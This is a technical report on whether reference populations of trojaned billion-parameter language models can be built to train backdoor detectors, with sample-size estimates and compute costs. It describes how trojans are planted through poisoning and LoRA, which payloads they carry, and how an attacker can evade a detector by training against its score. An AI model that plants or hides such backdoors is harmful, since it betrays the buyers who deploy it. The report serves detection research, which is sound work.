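# Feasibility of reference populations of trojaned billion-parameter language models

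## What a reference population is and what a detector learns from it

A reference population is a collection of neural networks, each labelled as clean or as containing a hidden behaviour that its builder planted, known as a trojan or backdoor. A program called a meta-classifier takes a whole network as input and learns from the labels to estimate the probability that a new network contains a trojan. Researchers have made such collections from thousands of small image and text classifiers. Language models with a billion or more parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that are adjusted during training) are harder to collect in this way because each one costs far more to make.

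### The buyer and the trojan

The typical user of a meta-classifier is a buyer who receives a model from someone else. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes buyers who download a model from a public hub or pay an outside party to train it. Either way, the buyer has the weights and can run the model, but has no access to the training data and does not know which input would set off a trojan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes a form of the attack that takes little effort, in which someone trains a trojan into a popular open model and uploads the result under a similar name. Such an upload could easily go unnoticed among the many other derived models. A 2026 report by the model hub Hugging Face, quoted by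 Constellation Research, counts 151,448 models derived from the Qwen family alone, with roughly 180 to 210 more added each day in the first seven months of the year.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a trojan into Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. They started from a half-trained version and continued its training on ordinary text mixed with poisoned samples. The trojaned model continues English text in English unless the input contains a particular string, after which it switches to German. The string is the trigger and the switch to German is the payload. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Souly and colleagues also measured how often the model stayed in English on prompts without the trigger, and on prompts with a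 similar-looking string in its place. The attack reached an ASR close to 100% without degrading either of these other two rates.

Ordinary testing fails because of that combination. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 25 poisoned examples, 4.2% of the training data, were enough to give a 1.5-billion-parameter model an ASR of 100% while its accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 95%. A buyer who ran a standard test set on this model would conclude that it works. The payload also doesn't have to look like a malfunction. For one group of TrojAI models, the evaluators built a trojan that makes the model answer the user's question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product related to the question.

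A detector can also easily mistake a clean but badly trained model for a trojaned one. Such a model can get one kind of input wrong every time, which looks much like a trojan from the outside. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms of this sort were a problem throughout TrojAI.

### From labelled models to a score

The builder makes a set of models f₁, …, fₘ and gives each a label bᵢ, which is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one. A feature function F turns each model into a fixed-length list of numbers. The builder fits an ordinary classifier, called the meta-classifier, to the pairs (F(fᵢ), bᵢ). The buyer examines a suspect model by computing F for it and reading the meta-classifier's score.

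Most of the design work is in choosing F. Raw weights make poor features, partly because there are so many and partly because neurons have no natural order, so two networks can compute the same function but list their neurons differently. Summary statistics avoid the problem. Yan and colleagues trained 100 copies of RoBERTa, a modest-sized text classifier, half of them with trojans. They took the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of the weights in every layer. They then fitted a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, on 80 of the models and used the other 20 to choose its settings. On 140 sentiment classifiers from a TrojAI round, the same type of detector flagged none of the clean models and caught 69% of the trojaned ones.

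Singular values are a more refined summary. They measure how much multiplying by a matrix stretches different directions, and reordering the rows or columns doesn't change them either. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) compute five statistics of this type for each of the four kinds of matrix in a language model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each word to the words before it. This gives 20 numbers per model, which they feed into a logistic regression, a classifier that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

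Both approaches need the weights. A buyer who can only query the model can instead send it a fixed set of probe inputs and use its answers as the features. This may reveal a trojan if the trojan slightly changes the model's output on inputs without the trigger, or if some probes happen to be close to the trigger.

The classifier learns whatever numerical differences separate the two groups of models, because nothing in the fitting step refers to triggers or payloads. These differences may be traces of the trojan or construction artefacts, which come from the recipe the builder used for each group.

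### How to read an AUC

Most results in this field are given as an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models score 0.6 and 0.1. The detector correctly orders three of the four trojaned–clean pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

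If the buyer had instead called every model above 0.5 trojaned, the same detector would have been right about two of the four models. AUC measures how well a detector ranks the models, regardless of the threshold. TrojAI switched to AUC for that reason. Its first metric, cross-entropy, penalizes confident errors severely, and teams whose detectors already separated the models fairly well were spending much of their time adjusting probabilities.

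AUC also doesn't depend on how common trojans are. Populations are usually half trojaned, while most models on a hub are presumably clean. If one model in a thousand carries a trojan, a detector that catches every trojan and wrongly flags 1% of clean models produces about ten false alarms for each trojaned model it finds.

### The first populations

The method goes back to two papers from 2019. In June, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, trained about 2,000 image classifiers on each of four datasets, half of them with trojans. They then optimised a few probe images together with a classifier that detects trojans from the networks' outputs on those images. The test models had different triggers from the training models, and the method reached AUCs between 0.94 and nearly 1.

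In October 2019, Xu, Wang and colleagues published a more general version, *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, which became a standard reference for later work. They call the models in their population shadow models because the defender trains them as stand-ins for the suspect model. In their experiments, the defender has only 2% of each training set, so the shadow models are weak. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the clean shadow models reach 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean models under test.

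Their main contribution was a way of making the trojans varied. An attacker could choose any trigger, so a population built around one trigger would prepare the detector for little else. Xu and colleagues therefore drew a fresh trojan at random for each trojaned shadow model. For an image x, the triggered version is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

Here m is a mask that marks the trigger's position and shape, t is the pattern, and α is its transparency. At α = 0 the pattern replaces the pixels under the mask, and as α approaches 1 it fades into the picture. The procedure also samples the label the trigger should produce and the proportion of poisoned data, from 5% to 50%. For film reviews, the trigger was a random phrase of one or two words, inserted at a random place.

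For each task, the researchers trained 2,048 trojaned and 2,048 clean shadow models, plus 256 of each for validation. They ran ten probe inputs through each model and fed the outputs, 100 numbers per model on a ten-class task, to a small two-layer network called the meta-classifier. The probes start as random noise. Because the defender owns the shadow models, training can pass gradients back through them and adjust the probes and the meta-classifier together. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so for the film reviews the researchers had to feed the probes in at the embedding layer, where words have already become vectors.

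The AUC averaged more than 97% across images, speech, electricity-meter readings and text. It was lowest, at 89%, on the film-review task, which is the closest to what a language model does.

Xu and colleagues ran two further experiments that help show what the meta-classifier had learned. In one, they trained a version on clean models only and had it flag anything unusual. It did very well on the meter readings but no better than chance on the film reviews and one of the image tasks, so the detector needed the trojaned half of the population for those two tasks. In the other, they tested the full detector on a kind of payload missing from its training. Every trojaned shadow model sent triggered inputs to one fixed label, whereas the new test models shifted each class to the next one along. The AUC stayed above 98% on all three tasks where they tried this, so the detector had learned something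 broader than the payload in its training set.

An attacker who knows the probes and the meta-classifier's weights can also evade the detector by adding its score to the training objective, so that training lowers the score while planting the trojan. Xu and colleagues found that this always worked against the basic system and made the attack almost no less effective. When they chose the meta-classifier's weights at random for each use and tuned only the probes, the AUC under such attacks rose back to around 90%. A buyer who relies on a population therefore has reason to keep the finished detector private.

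### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Xu and colleagues trained most of their models from random starting weights. For a language model, that stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text over an enormous corpus. Hardly anyone building a population can afford to repeat it. The usual alternative is to take one pretrained model, the base model, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on a much smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. If W is a weight matrix of the base model and W′ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight update is ΔW = W′ − W. The update for the whole model contains as many numbers as the model itself (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*).

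LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is their way of shrinking it. Training leaves W frozen and learns two thin matrices whose product serves as the update:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number the builder chooses. In practice a constant scaling factor multiplies BA. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base when training begins. A LoRA adapter is the set of A and B pairs for all the matrices the builder adapts.

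A and B together contain r(d + k) numbers, while the full matrix contains d × k. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8. At those sizes, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, 1/256 of the 16,777,216 in the full update.

A shared base changes the detector's task as well as the cost of building the population. Fine-tuned models inherit the base's neuron ordering, so it makes sense to subtract the base and study only the update. With LoRA, the update is a low-rank product BA, which often arrives as a separate file. At rank 8, BA has at most eight nonzero singular values, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take their 20 numbers from BA. However, a supplier can add BA into W and ship only the sum, and the buyer then has to know the base to recover the update.

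### One model is one training example

A meta-classifier learns from models, and each finished model, whatever its size, supplies only one example, whereas an image dataset can hold millions. Xu and colleagues needed about 12 seconds on a single graphics card to train a shadow model for handwritten digits, and about 14 hours to train all 4,096. Souly and colleagues pretrained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned data, in what they describe as the largest experiments of their kind. They produced 72 models in four sizes, without a matching set of clean models.

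Larger models may also need more examples. Reese and colleagues observed that detection from weight statistics got worse as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They interpreted the trend cautiously, partly because a bigger model yields more features, and a classifier with more features needs more training examples to avoid overfitting.

Over the whole programme, TrojAI's evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned and the largest with 9 billion parameters. They supplied 1,656 training models for a 2021 round on sentiment classification, but only 12 and 11 for the two 2024 rounds on detecting trojans in large language models. Cost was one reason, but the organisers had also been cutting the training sets to encourage detectors that need few examples.

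To limit cost, Reese and colleagues fine-tuned all of their language models from existing ones. They acknowledge that this makes the problem significantly easier for a detector that examines weights. Networks trained from different random starts end up with very different weights, but models fine-tuned from the same source have similar weights, so the detector can search each model's small difference from the source for anything odd. A high AUC on such a population is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a suspect model whose base the buyer cannot identify.

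## How many models a detector needs

The best measurements of how a detector improves as it is trained on more models come from networks much smaller than today's language models. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) made these measurements in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, using a simple detector that did well in most of the TrojAI rounds they tried. Reese and colleagues describe the same method in TrojAI's final report.

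### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues flatten each model's weights into one long list of numbers, treat each number as a coordinate, and look for a flat boundary with the clean models on one side and the trojaned models on the other. All the models must have the same architecture, so that each position in the list corresponds to a weight in every model. For many architectures the list has tens or hundreds of millions of entries, too many for a classifier to handle well, so they keep only the weights that look useful.

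To find these, they treat each weight as a small detector of its own. They take the weight in position k, rank the training models by its value, and compute the AUC of that ranking. The weight's score is

σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|

The absolute value is there because a weight that tends to be lower in trojaned models is as useful as one that tends to be higher. They keep the 1,000 weights with the highest scores and fit a logistic regression to them:

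p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of 1,000 selected weights, w and b are the numbers the regression learns, and p is the estimated probability that the model is trojaned.

In most configurations, Huster and colleagues first test each block of weights separately on held-out models, then draw the 1,000 weights from the best 25 blocks. Without this step, a language model's table of word vectors could fill most of the 1,000 places through size alone, because it may have 20 million weights while a normalisation layer has 64. Huster and colleagues also rescale the weights by their standard deviation and, where the models share a base, first subtract the base model's weights.

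This detector reached an AUC of 0.96 on a TrojAI object-detection round, 0.99 on image classification, 0.97 on question answering, and 1.00 and 0.89 on two reinforcement-learning rounds. It scored 0.52 on round 13, where the test trojans differed from the training trojans.

A much shorter description of the models worked less well. For some of the image classifiers, Huster and colleagues recorded only the overall magnitude of each block of weights and trained a random forest on those numbers. It labelled 64% of held-out models correctly. Much of the evidence of a trojan was apparently in particular weights. A detector that looks for particular weights must choose among millions, so it needs enough models to distinguish weights that reliably indicate a trojan from weights that match the labels by chance.

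### The learning curves

Huster and colleagues tested their method with different numbers of training models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which supplied 250 labelled networks for each of four image tasks. A few training models were enough for some architectures, but it generally needed about 50 to work well.

They also trained 400 small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The networks covered only two architectures and two triggers, and every trojan had an ASR of 100%. After the researchers sorted the values in each block to remove the arbitrary order of the neurons, 20 training models were enough for an AUC above 0.95 on both architectures. These conditions are favourable, so 20 is probably close to the minimum for a detector of this kind.

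TrojAI's round 9 was harder. Its models performed three language tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, labelling names in text, and answering questions about a passage. For each task the evaluators used three architectures, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and Electra. Huster and colleagues needed a separate classifier for each of the nine combinations of task and architecture, so each classifier had about 23 of the 210 training models. Some classifiers worked, but many did poorly.

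After the round closed, the organisers released the test models, and Huster and colleagues added them to the training set. NIST, the US standards institute that ran the evaluation, lists 420 test models in its *nlp-summary-jan2022*, so the enlarged training set had 630 models, or 70 per classifier, which is well above 50. On a third group, the holdout models, all nine classifiers now reached an AUC of at least 0.6, but the average was still a mediocre 0.77.

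One likely reason is the variety of the trojans. NIST lists 17 trigger configurations for the round, ten of them for question answering. Some triggers work only in one part of the text. Some make the model treat an answerable question as unanswerable, while others make it give the trigger as the answer. If about half of the 23 models were trojaned, a question-answering classifier had roughly one example of each configuration to learn from. Adding the test models would have raised this to three or four. Yet the same method scored 0.97 on round 15, which also involved question answering, with 40 training models per architecture, so the number of models needed depends on the population.

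Testing a detector also requires models. NIST set aside 840 models for the test and holdout sets of round 9, four times as many as it released for training. If a detector guesses at random on n clean and n trojaned models, its AUC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1/√(6n). With ten models of each kind, the standard deviation is 0.13, and a guessing detector will score 0.7 or better about 7% of the time. With 210 of each, the standard deviation falls to 0.03.

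### Why larger models need more examples

The selection step searches more weights in a larger model, so it finds more that separate the clean and trojaned training models by chance. With 10 models in each class, there are 184,756 ways to choose which 10 have the highest values of a given weight. Two of these separate the classes perfectly, so a weight unrelated to the trojan has a 1 in 92,378 chance of doing so. A model with a billion such weights would have about 10,800 that separate the classes by chance, and these could fill all 1,000 places in the detector. With 25 models in each class, the expected number drops to about 0.00002.

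Real traces of a trojan rarely separate trojaned from clean models perfectly, so noise weights that separate them fairly well by chance can match them. The table estimates roughly how many training models, half of them trojaned, are needed for no more than 1,000 noise weights to match an informative weight. The estimate uses the standard normal approximation for the AUC of a random guess.

| AUC of an informative weight on its own | 10 million weights per model | 1 billion weights per model |
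|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 130 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 510 | 800 |

Making the model a hundred times larger raises the number of models a detector needs by a little over half, but the increase would be greater if the added size also weakened the trace. Weakening the trace from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the number about ninefold, because it grows with the inverse square of the trace's distance from 0.5.

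These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because a logistic regression can combine many weak weights and tolerate some noise among them. Medical researchers have had the same problem choosing genes to predict breast cancer outcomes. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* found that it might take thousands of samples for two selections to share half their genes, but only 200 to 300 for their predictions to agree in 90% to 95% of cases. Two trojan detectors could likewise rely on different weights and still classify models the same way.

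A small population can also make a useless detector look excellent. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a teaching example with 10,000 features of pure noise and 60 random labels. Accuracy is 93.3% if the researcher selects the best features using all 60 cases before dividing the data for cross-validation. It falls to 51.7%, about chance, if the selection is repeated inside each training portion. Anyone who picks 1,000 weights out of a billion has to take the same precaution. The TrojAI leaderboard scores don't have this weakness, because NIST keeps the test models on its own server.

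Traces of a trojan may get fainter as models grow. Reese and colleagues argue that when a network has barely enough capacity for its task, planting a trojan visibly disturbs weights it needs, whereas a network with spare capacity can carry the trojan in many small changes that look like ordinary variation. Huster and colleagues saw a hint of this in round 9, where their question-answering detectors did better on the simpler DistilBERT and Electra than on RoBERTa.

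The most direct test is the TrojAI experiment by a team at the International Computer Science Institute, in which detection from weight statistics got worse as models grew. The classifier may have had too few training examples for the extra features. Reese and colleagues also point out that the architectures differ in more than size. A trojan may show more clearly in ResNet image classifiers than in older VGG ones. A cleaner experiment would enlarge a single architecture and increase the number of training models along with it.

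LoRA adapters may ease both difficulties because they have far fewer parameters than a full update. The detector has less to search, and the trojan has less room to spread.

### A thousand adapters can count as twenty

Training an adapter takes so little compute that a builder can make many by rerunning one script with a new random seed each time. The base model, data, training method, trigger type, payload and settings stay the same, so the resulting adapters are likely to be similar, and the detector learns less from them than it would from the same number of varied adapters.

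Statisticians face this problem when they survey several patients from each of a number of medical practices. Suppose that some measured property of the models has variance s², and that any two models from the same recipe have correlation ρ, while models from different recipes are independent. The sum over a group of m models then has variance ms² + m(m − 1)ρs². This is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent models. A population of n models in groups of m therefore pins down an average about as well as a smaller number of independent models:

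n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

New recipes are a much better use of the computing budget than new seeds. If 1,000 adapters come from 10 recipes, 100 from each, and ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 and the effective number is about 20. Training 9,000 more adapters from the same 10 recipes leaves it at about 20. If the builder spreads the original 1,000 over 100 recipes, with 10 adapters from each, the effective number rises to 182.

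The value of 0.5 for ρ is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* (Littenberg and MacLean, 2006) measured ρ for 112 patient characteristics and found a median of about 0.02 and a maximum of 0.29. Artificially generated material can be far more repetitive. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each rule used to generate them. The correlation within a rule was between 0.87 and 0.91, so about 40 questions carried as much information as one independent question. Adapters from a single script are probably more like these questions than like patients. The 1,000 adapters would count as 11 independent ones if ρ were 0.9, and as 336 if it were 0.02.

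A builder can estimate ρ from a pilot population with several adapters from each of several recipes. The quantity to measure is the share of the total variance that lies between recipes. For groups of equal size m, the estimator that Littenberg and MacLean use becomes

ρ = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + m)

F is the variance between recipes divided by the variance within them, as a standard analysis of variance computes it. With 10 adapters per recipe and an F of 11, ρ is 10/20, or 0.5. Different properties of the same adapters will give different values of ρ, so it makes sense to calculate it from the detector's final score, separately for clean and trojaned models. A pilot with only a few recipes will give an imprecise estimate. Baygin and colleagues recommend treating the number of groups, here the number of recipes, as the main guide to sample size. Counting recipes is also sensible because the formula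 describes the precision of an average and applies only loosely to training a classifier.

Models trained with slightly different settings may not count as different recipes. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) describes 261 adapted models that predict brain activity. The errors these models shared depended little on the seed, the LoRA rank, the choice of layer or the subset of training data, and much more on the base model and the architecture of the output stage. The same caution applies to test sets. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) fixes the rank and the adapted layer in its main experiments, and its held-out adapters differ from the others in their seeds, so a good score is mostly evidence that the detector can recognise another run of a familiar recipe.

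### Covering many kinds of trojan

A buyer rarely knows which base model, trigger, payload or training method an attacker would choose. A population covering three base models, four types of trigger, three payloads and two training methods would have 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. At 50 models per combination, it would need 3,600 models, and a fourth base model would add another 1,200.

Clean models have no trigger or payload, so the builder can train fewer of them by reusing the same ones for every trojan planted in a given base by a given method. With 25 trojaned models for each of the 72 combinations and 25 clean models for each of the six pairs of base and method, the total falls to 1,950. More than 90% of the population is then trojaned, and each clean model is used in many comparisons.

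Some adapter collections have already reached such numbers. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) released PADBench, a benchmark of 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters that covers five datasets, four ways of poisoning text, five methods of training adapters and several base models. Even this total is modest for so wide a range. An even split over the 100 combinations of dataset, poisoning method and adapter method would give 133 adapters for each, or about 27 if they were also divided among five base models.

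A detector needs fewer than 50 models for every combination if training on one kind of trojan helps it detect another. Xu and colleagues' detector, for example, recognised a payload that was missing from its training population. Linear weight classification can't transfer between architectures, because its features are positions in one architecture. If training transferred across everything except the base model, 50 models for each of the three bases would be enough, or 150 in all. But 50 per base may be too few, since Round 9's classifiers each had about 70 models with mixed triggers and averaged only 0.77.

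## What a population costs in computing, storage and labour

A useful population may need from 150 to several thousand models, and its cost depends mostly on how much text each model processes in training. Training a thousand LoRA adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model costs about $500 in computing, while pretraining a thousand models of that size would cost about $11 million.

### Counting operations

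Developers estimate the cost of training by counting arithmetic operations. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments into which a language model divides text. To predict the next token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network. It spends another 2N operations per token carrying the error back from layer to layer, and 2N more finding how each weight should change. The total number of operations is

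C = 6ND

A LoRA run still has to carry the error back through the frozen layers, but it doesn't have to find how the frozen weights should change. The adapter's own weights are too few to matter, so the total is about

C = 4ND

This is two-thirds of the compute used in full training. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* also gives about 67%, citing research at Thinking Machines Lab.

The H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, has a peak speed of nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. A well-run training job achieves about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹¹) = 5.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 4,100 GPU-hours. A LoRA run on 10 million tokens, for example 20,000 texts of 500 tokens each, takes 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 12 minutes on one GPU. The LoRA run needs 21,000 times fewer operations, almost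 entirely because it uses 14,000 times less text.

Resuming pretraining falls between the two. When Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching trojan in Pythia, most runs lasted 100 to 300 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. By the formula, 100 steps take about 6 GPU-hours.

### The price of a thousand models

According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The table uses the lower figure.

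| How the builder makes each 7-billion-parameter model | GPU-hours per model | Computing for 1,000 models | Storage for 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 140 billion tokens | 4,100 | $11.2 million | 14 TB |
| Resumed pretraining on 210 million tokens | 6 | $17,000 | 14 TB |
| Full fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 0.29 | $800 | 14 TB |
| LoRA at rank 16 on 10 million tokens | 0.19 | $530 | 0.08 TB |

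These prices may not last. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Switching to newer hardware would not obviously save money. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a late-November price of $9.52 per hour for the B200, a later Nvidia GPU. The B200 therefore costs about three and a half times as much as the H100 but is only a little over twice as fast at this kind of arithmetic.

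### How the formula compares with real runs

Several developers have published enough detail to check the pretraining estimate. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of the open Qwen3 design from scratch on about 96 billion tokens for *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix sources of training text, gives GPU-hours for models of 1 and 4 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports training an open 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, using 512 GPUs for 9.5 days and then 1,024 for 35 days. All three projects used H100s or similar GPUs with about the same peak speed.

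| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Actual GPU-hours | GPU-hours by formula | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 96 billion | 422 | 240 | 1.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 96 billion | 710 | 679 | 1.05 |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 96 billion | 1,728 | 1,597 | 1.1 |
| *LinMix* | 1 billion | 32 billion | 233 | 133 | 1.7 |
| *LinMix* | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1,700 | 1,333 | 1.3 |
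| *Olmo 3* | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 977,000 | 733,000 | 1.3 |

The formula always underestimates, and the error is largest for the smallest models. This is partly because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which is a larger share of the total in a small model. For models of 4 billion parameters or more, adding a third to the estimate would have covered every run in the table.

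The fine-tuning estimates are probably further off. Before Hu and colleagues tested their 4-billion-parameter models as assistants, they fine-tuned them for five passes over about 144,000 examples, which took 62 GPU-hours per model. If every example had filled the 4,096-token limit, the formula would give 49 GPU-hours. Many of the examples were short shell commands, so the real token count must have been much lower and the formula's underestimate much larger. LoRA runs will probably take several times longer than the estimated 12 minutes. Even at ten times the estimate, a thousand adapters would cost only $5,300.

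Finished runs also account for only part of the computing a project uses. The experiments reported in *LinMix* used about 34,000 GPU-hours, but the whole project used about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs. The gap can be far wider for a new base model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports about 1.5 million GPU-hours for the final training runs of the Olmo 3 models, of a total of roughly 13.2 million.

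### Memory and storage

Full fine-tuning needs only half as much computing again as LoRA. The more important difference is in memory and storage.

At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB. In a common set-up for full fine-tuning, the GPU also has to hold a gradient for each weight, a more precise copy of the weight, and two running averages that determine the size of the next change. This brings the total to 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB. An H100 has 80 GB, so the builder has to split each run between at least two GPUs or move some of the data off the GPU. A LoRA run needs the extra bytes only for the adapter, so it fits easily on one GPU.

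The size of an adapter follows from the r(d + k) numbers that each adapted matrix requires. Llama 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, has 32 layers. Each layer has four matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and three of 4,096 × 11,008. At rank 16, adapting all seven takes

16 × (4 × 8,192 + 3 × 15,104) ≈ 1.25 million numbers

per layer, or 40 million for the whole model. At two bytes each, that is 80 MB. A thousand adapters fit on a laptop along with one copy of the base, while a thousand fully fine-tuned models fill 14 TB. Whoever trains the detector then has to read all 14 TB again for each new set of features that needs the full weights. At 1 GB per second, one pass takes about four hours.

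### A trillion parameters

The largest open models of 2026 have about a trillion parameters. Most models of this size are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. N in the formula is then the number of parameters active for each token. If that number is 40 billion, a LoRA run on 10 million tokens takes 1.1 GPU-hours.

The GPUs still have to hold the entire model. At two bytes per weight that is 2 TB, enough to fill 25 H100s before training starts, so the builder would probably rent four servers with eight GPUs each. Training an adapter on all 32 GPUs takes about two minutes. Loading the model could easily take longer, so it would make sense to keep the base model in memory and train the adapters one after another. If each adapter occupied the servers for 15 minutes, including some testing, a thousand would take 8,000 GPU-hours and cost about $22,000.

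Full fine-tuning at this size would need 16 TB of GPU memory, or 200 H100s, and a thousand finished models would take up 2,000 TB of storage. Pretraining one such model on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.5 million GPU-hours and cost about $7 million by the formula, so a thousand would cost about $7 billion. A laboratory with a modest budget could therefore build a population of adapters for the largest open models, but nobody is likely to pretrain a whole population.

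### What TrojAI built

The 19,264 models in TrojAI's data sets take up 3,259 GB. The programme's three rounds on large language models contain 1% of the models but take up 25% of the storage. A sentiment classifier from the March 2021 round averages 13 MB, while a model from the April 2024 language-model round averages nearly 13 GB.

TrojAI's evaluators trained models from scratch wherever they could, but computing costs forced them to fine-tune existing language models. Those costs are a weaker explanation for how few of these models participants received. The evaluators released 1,656 sentiment classifiers for training in March 2021 but only 48 in the April round. That round had another 960 models in its test and holdout sets, and 2,106 more that the evaluators never used. They kept the training sets small on purpose, to encourage detectors that need few examples. In some later rounds they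 provided only one clean model and one trojaned one.

The evaluators followed the same policy in October 2024, when they built 147 language models for a detection round and released 11 for training. The April 2024 round looks more like a real shortage, since it had only 24 models in total. TrojAI's final report lists 12 of them as training models, but NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists only two, one fully fine-tuned and one made with LoRA. Both contain trojans, and NIST refers participants to Hugging Face for clean examples. A team that wanted a meta-classifier for this round had to build its own population, because two trojaned models are too few to train one.

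The evaluators also trained 28,235 models that they left out of the data sets. Some failed the accuracy criteria, and others were surplus from runs that planted trojans in bulk. The final report doesn't separate the two groups, so the failure rate is unknown. Overall, the evaluators trained about two and a half models for every one they used. More than half of the unused models, 15,464, came from the March 2021 sentiment round, where each model was small and took little compute to train. A 2023 question-answering round had 390 unused models and 360 in use. The report lists no unused models for the language-model rounds.

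### Models pretrained on poisoned text

Several groups have pretrained trojaned language models from scratch to study attacks, and they chose their models for that purpose.

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training text or only a fixed number of documents. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. With three random seeds per configuration, this made 72 models. The trojan's payload was gibberish output, and as few as 250 documents were enough to implant it at every size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

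By the formula, the 72 runs needed about 175,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $480,000 at the October price. The nine models with 13 billion parameters account for more than 70% of this.

These models would make a poor reference population. The attack failed in all 24 runs with 100 poisoned documents, which leaves 48 working trojans: 18 at each of the two smaller sizes and 6 at each of the larger ones. All 48 have the same kind of payload, and there are no clean models for comparison. The 24 failures can't simply replace clean models, because they also trained on poisoned text and may carry faint traces of it. Souly and colleagues released neither their code nor their data, citing the risk of misuse.

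*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project that covered more payloads, tested whether trojans from pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. It used models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, and seven poisoning settings. Four settings used different amounts of poison to make the model output gibberish. The other three made it repeat its prompt, comply with harmful requests, or make false or biased claims.

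The formula gives about 61 × 10²¹ operations for those 35 runs. Zhang and colleagues report about 175 × 10²¹ for all their experiments, with their GPUs working at roughly 35% of peak speed. Dividing 61 by 0.35 gives about 175, so their figure probably includes the GPU capacity that went unused.

Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 checkpoints, or saved versions of the models, one for each of three training stages in each run. The three checkpoints from a run share most of their training history, so the release contains far fewer than 105 independent examples. Some also lack a working trojan. The false beliefs have no trigger, the payload of complying with harmful requests didn't measurably survive later training, and the gibberish payload was unreliable at the lowest amount of poison. This leaves about 20 finished models with a clear trojan, four at each size.

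The models are also weaker than the ones a buyer would examine. To save money, Zhang and colleagues stopped training at 5% of the usual amount for this design. Their clean 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version.

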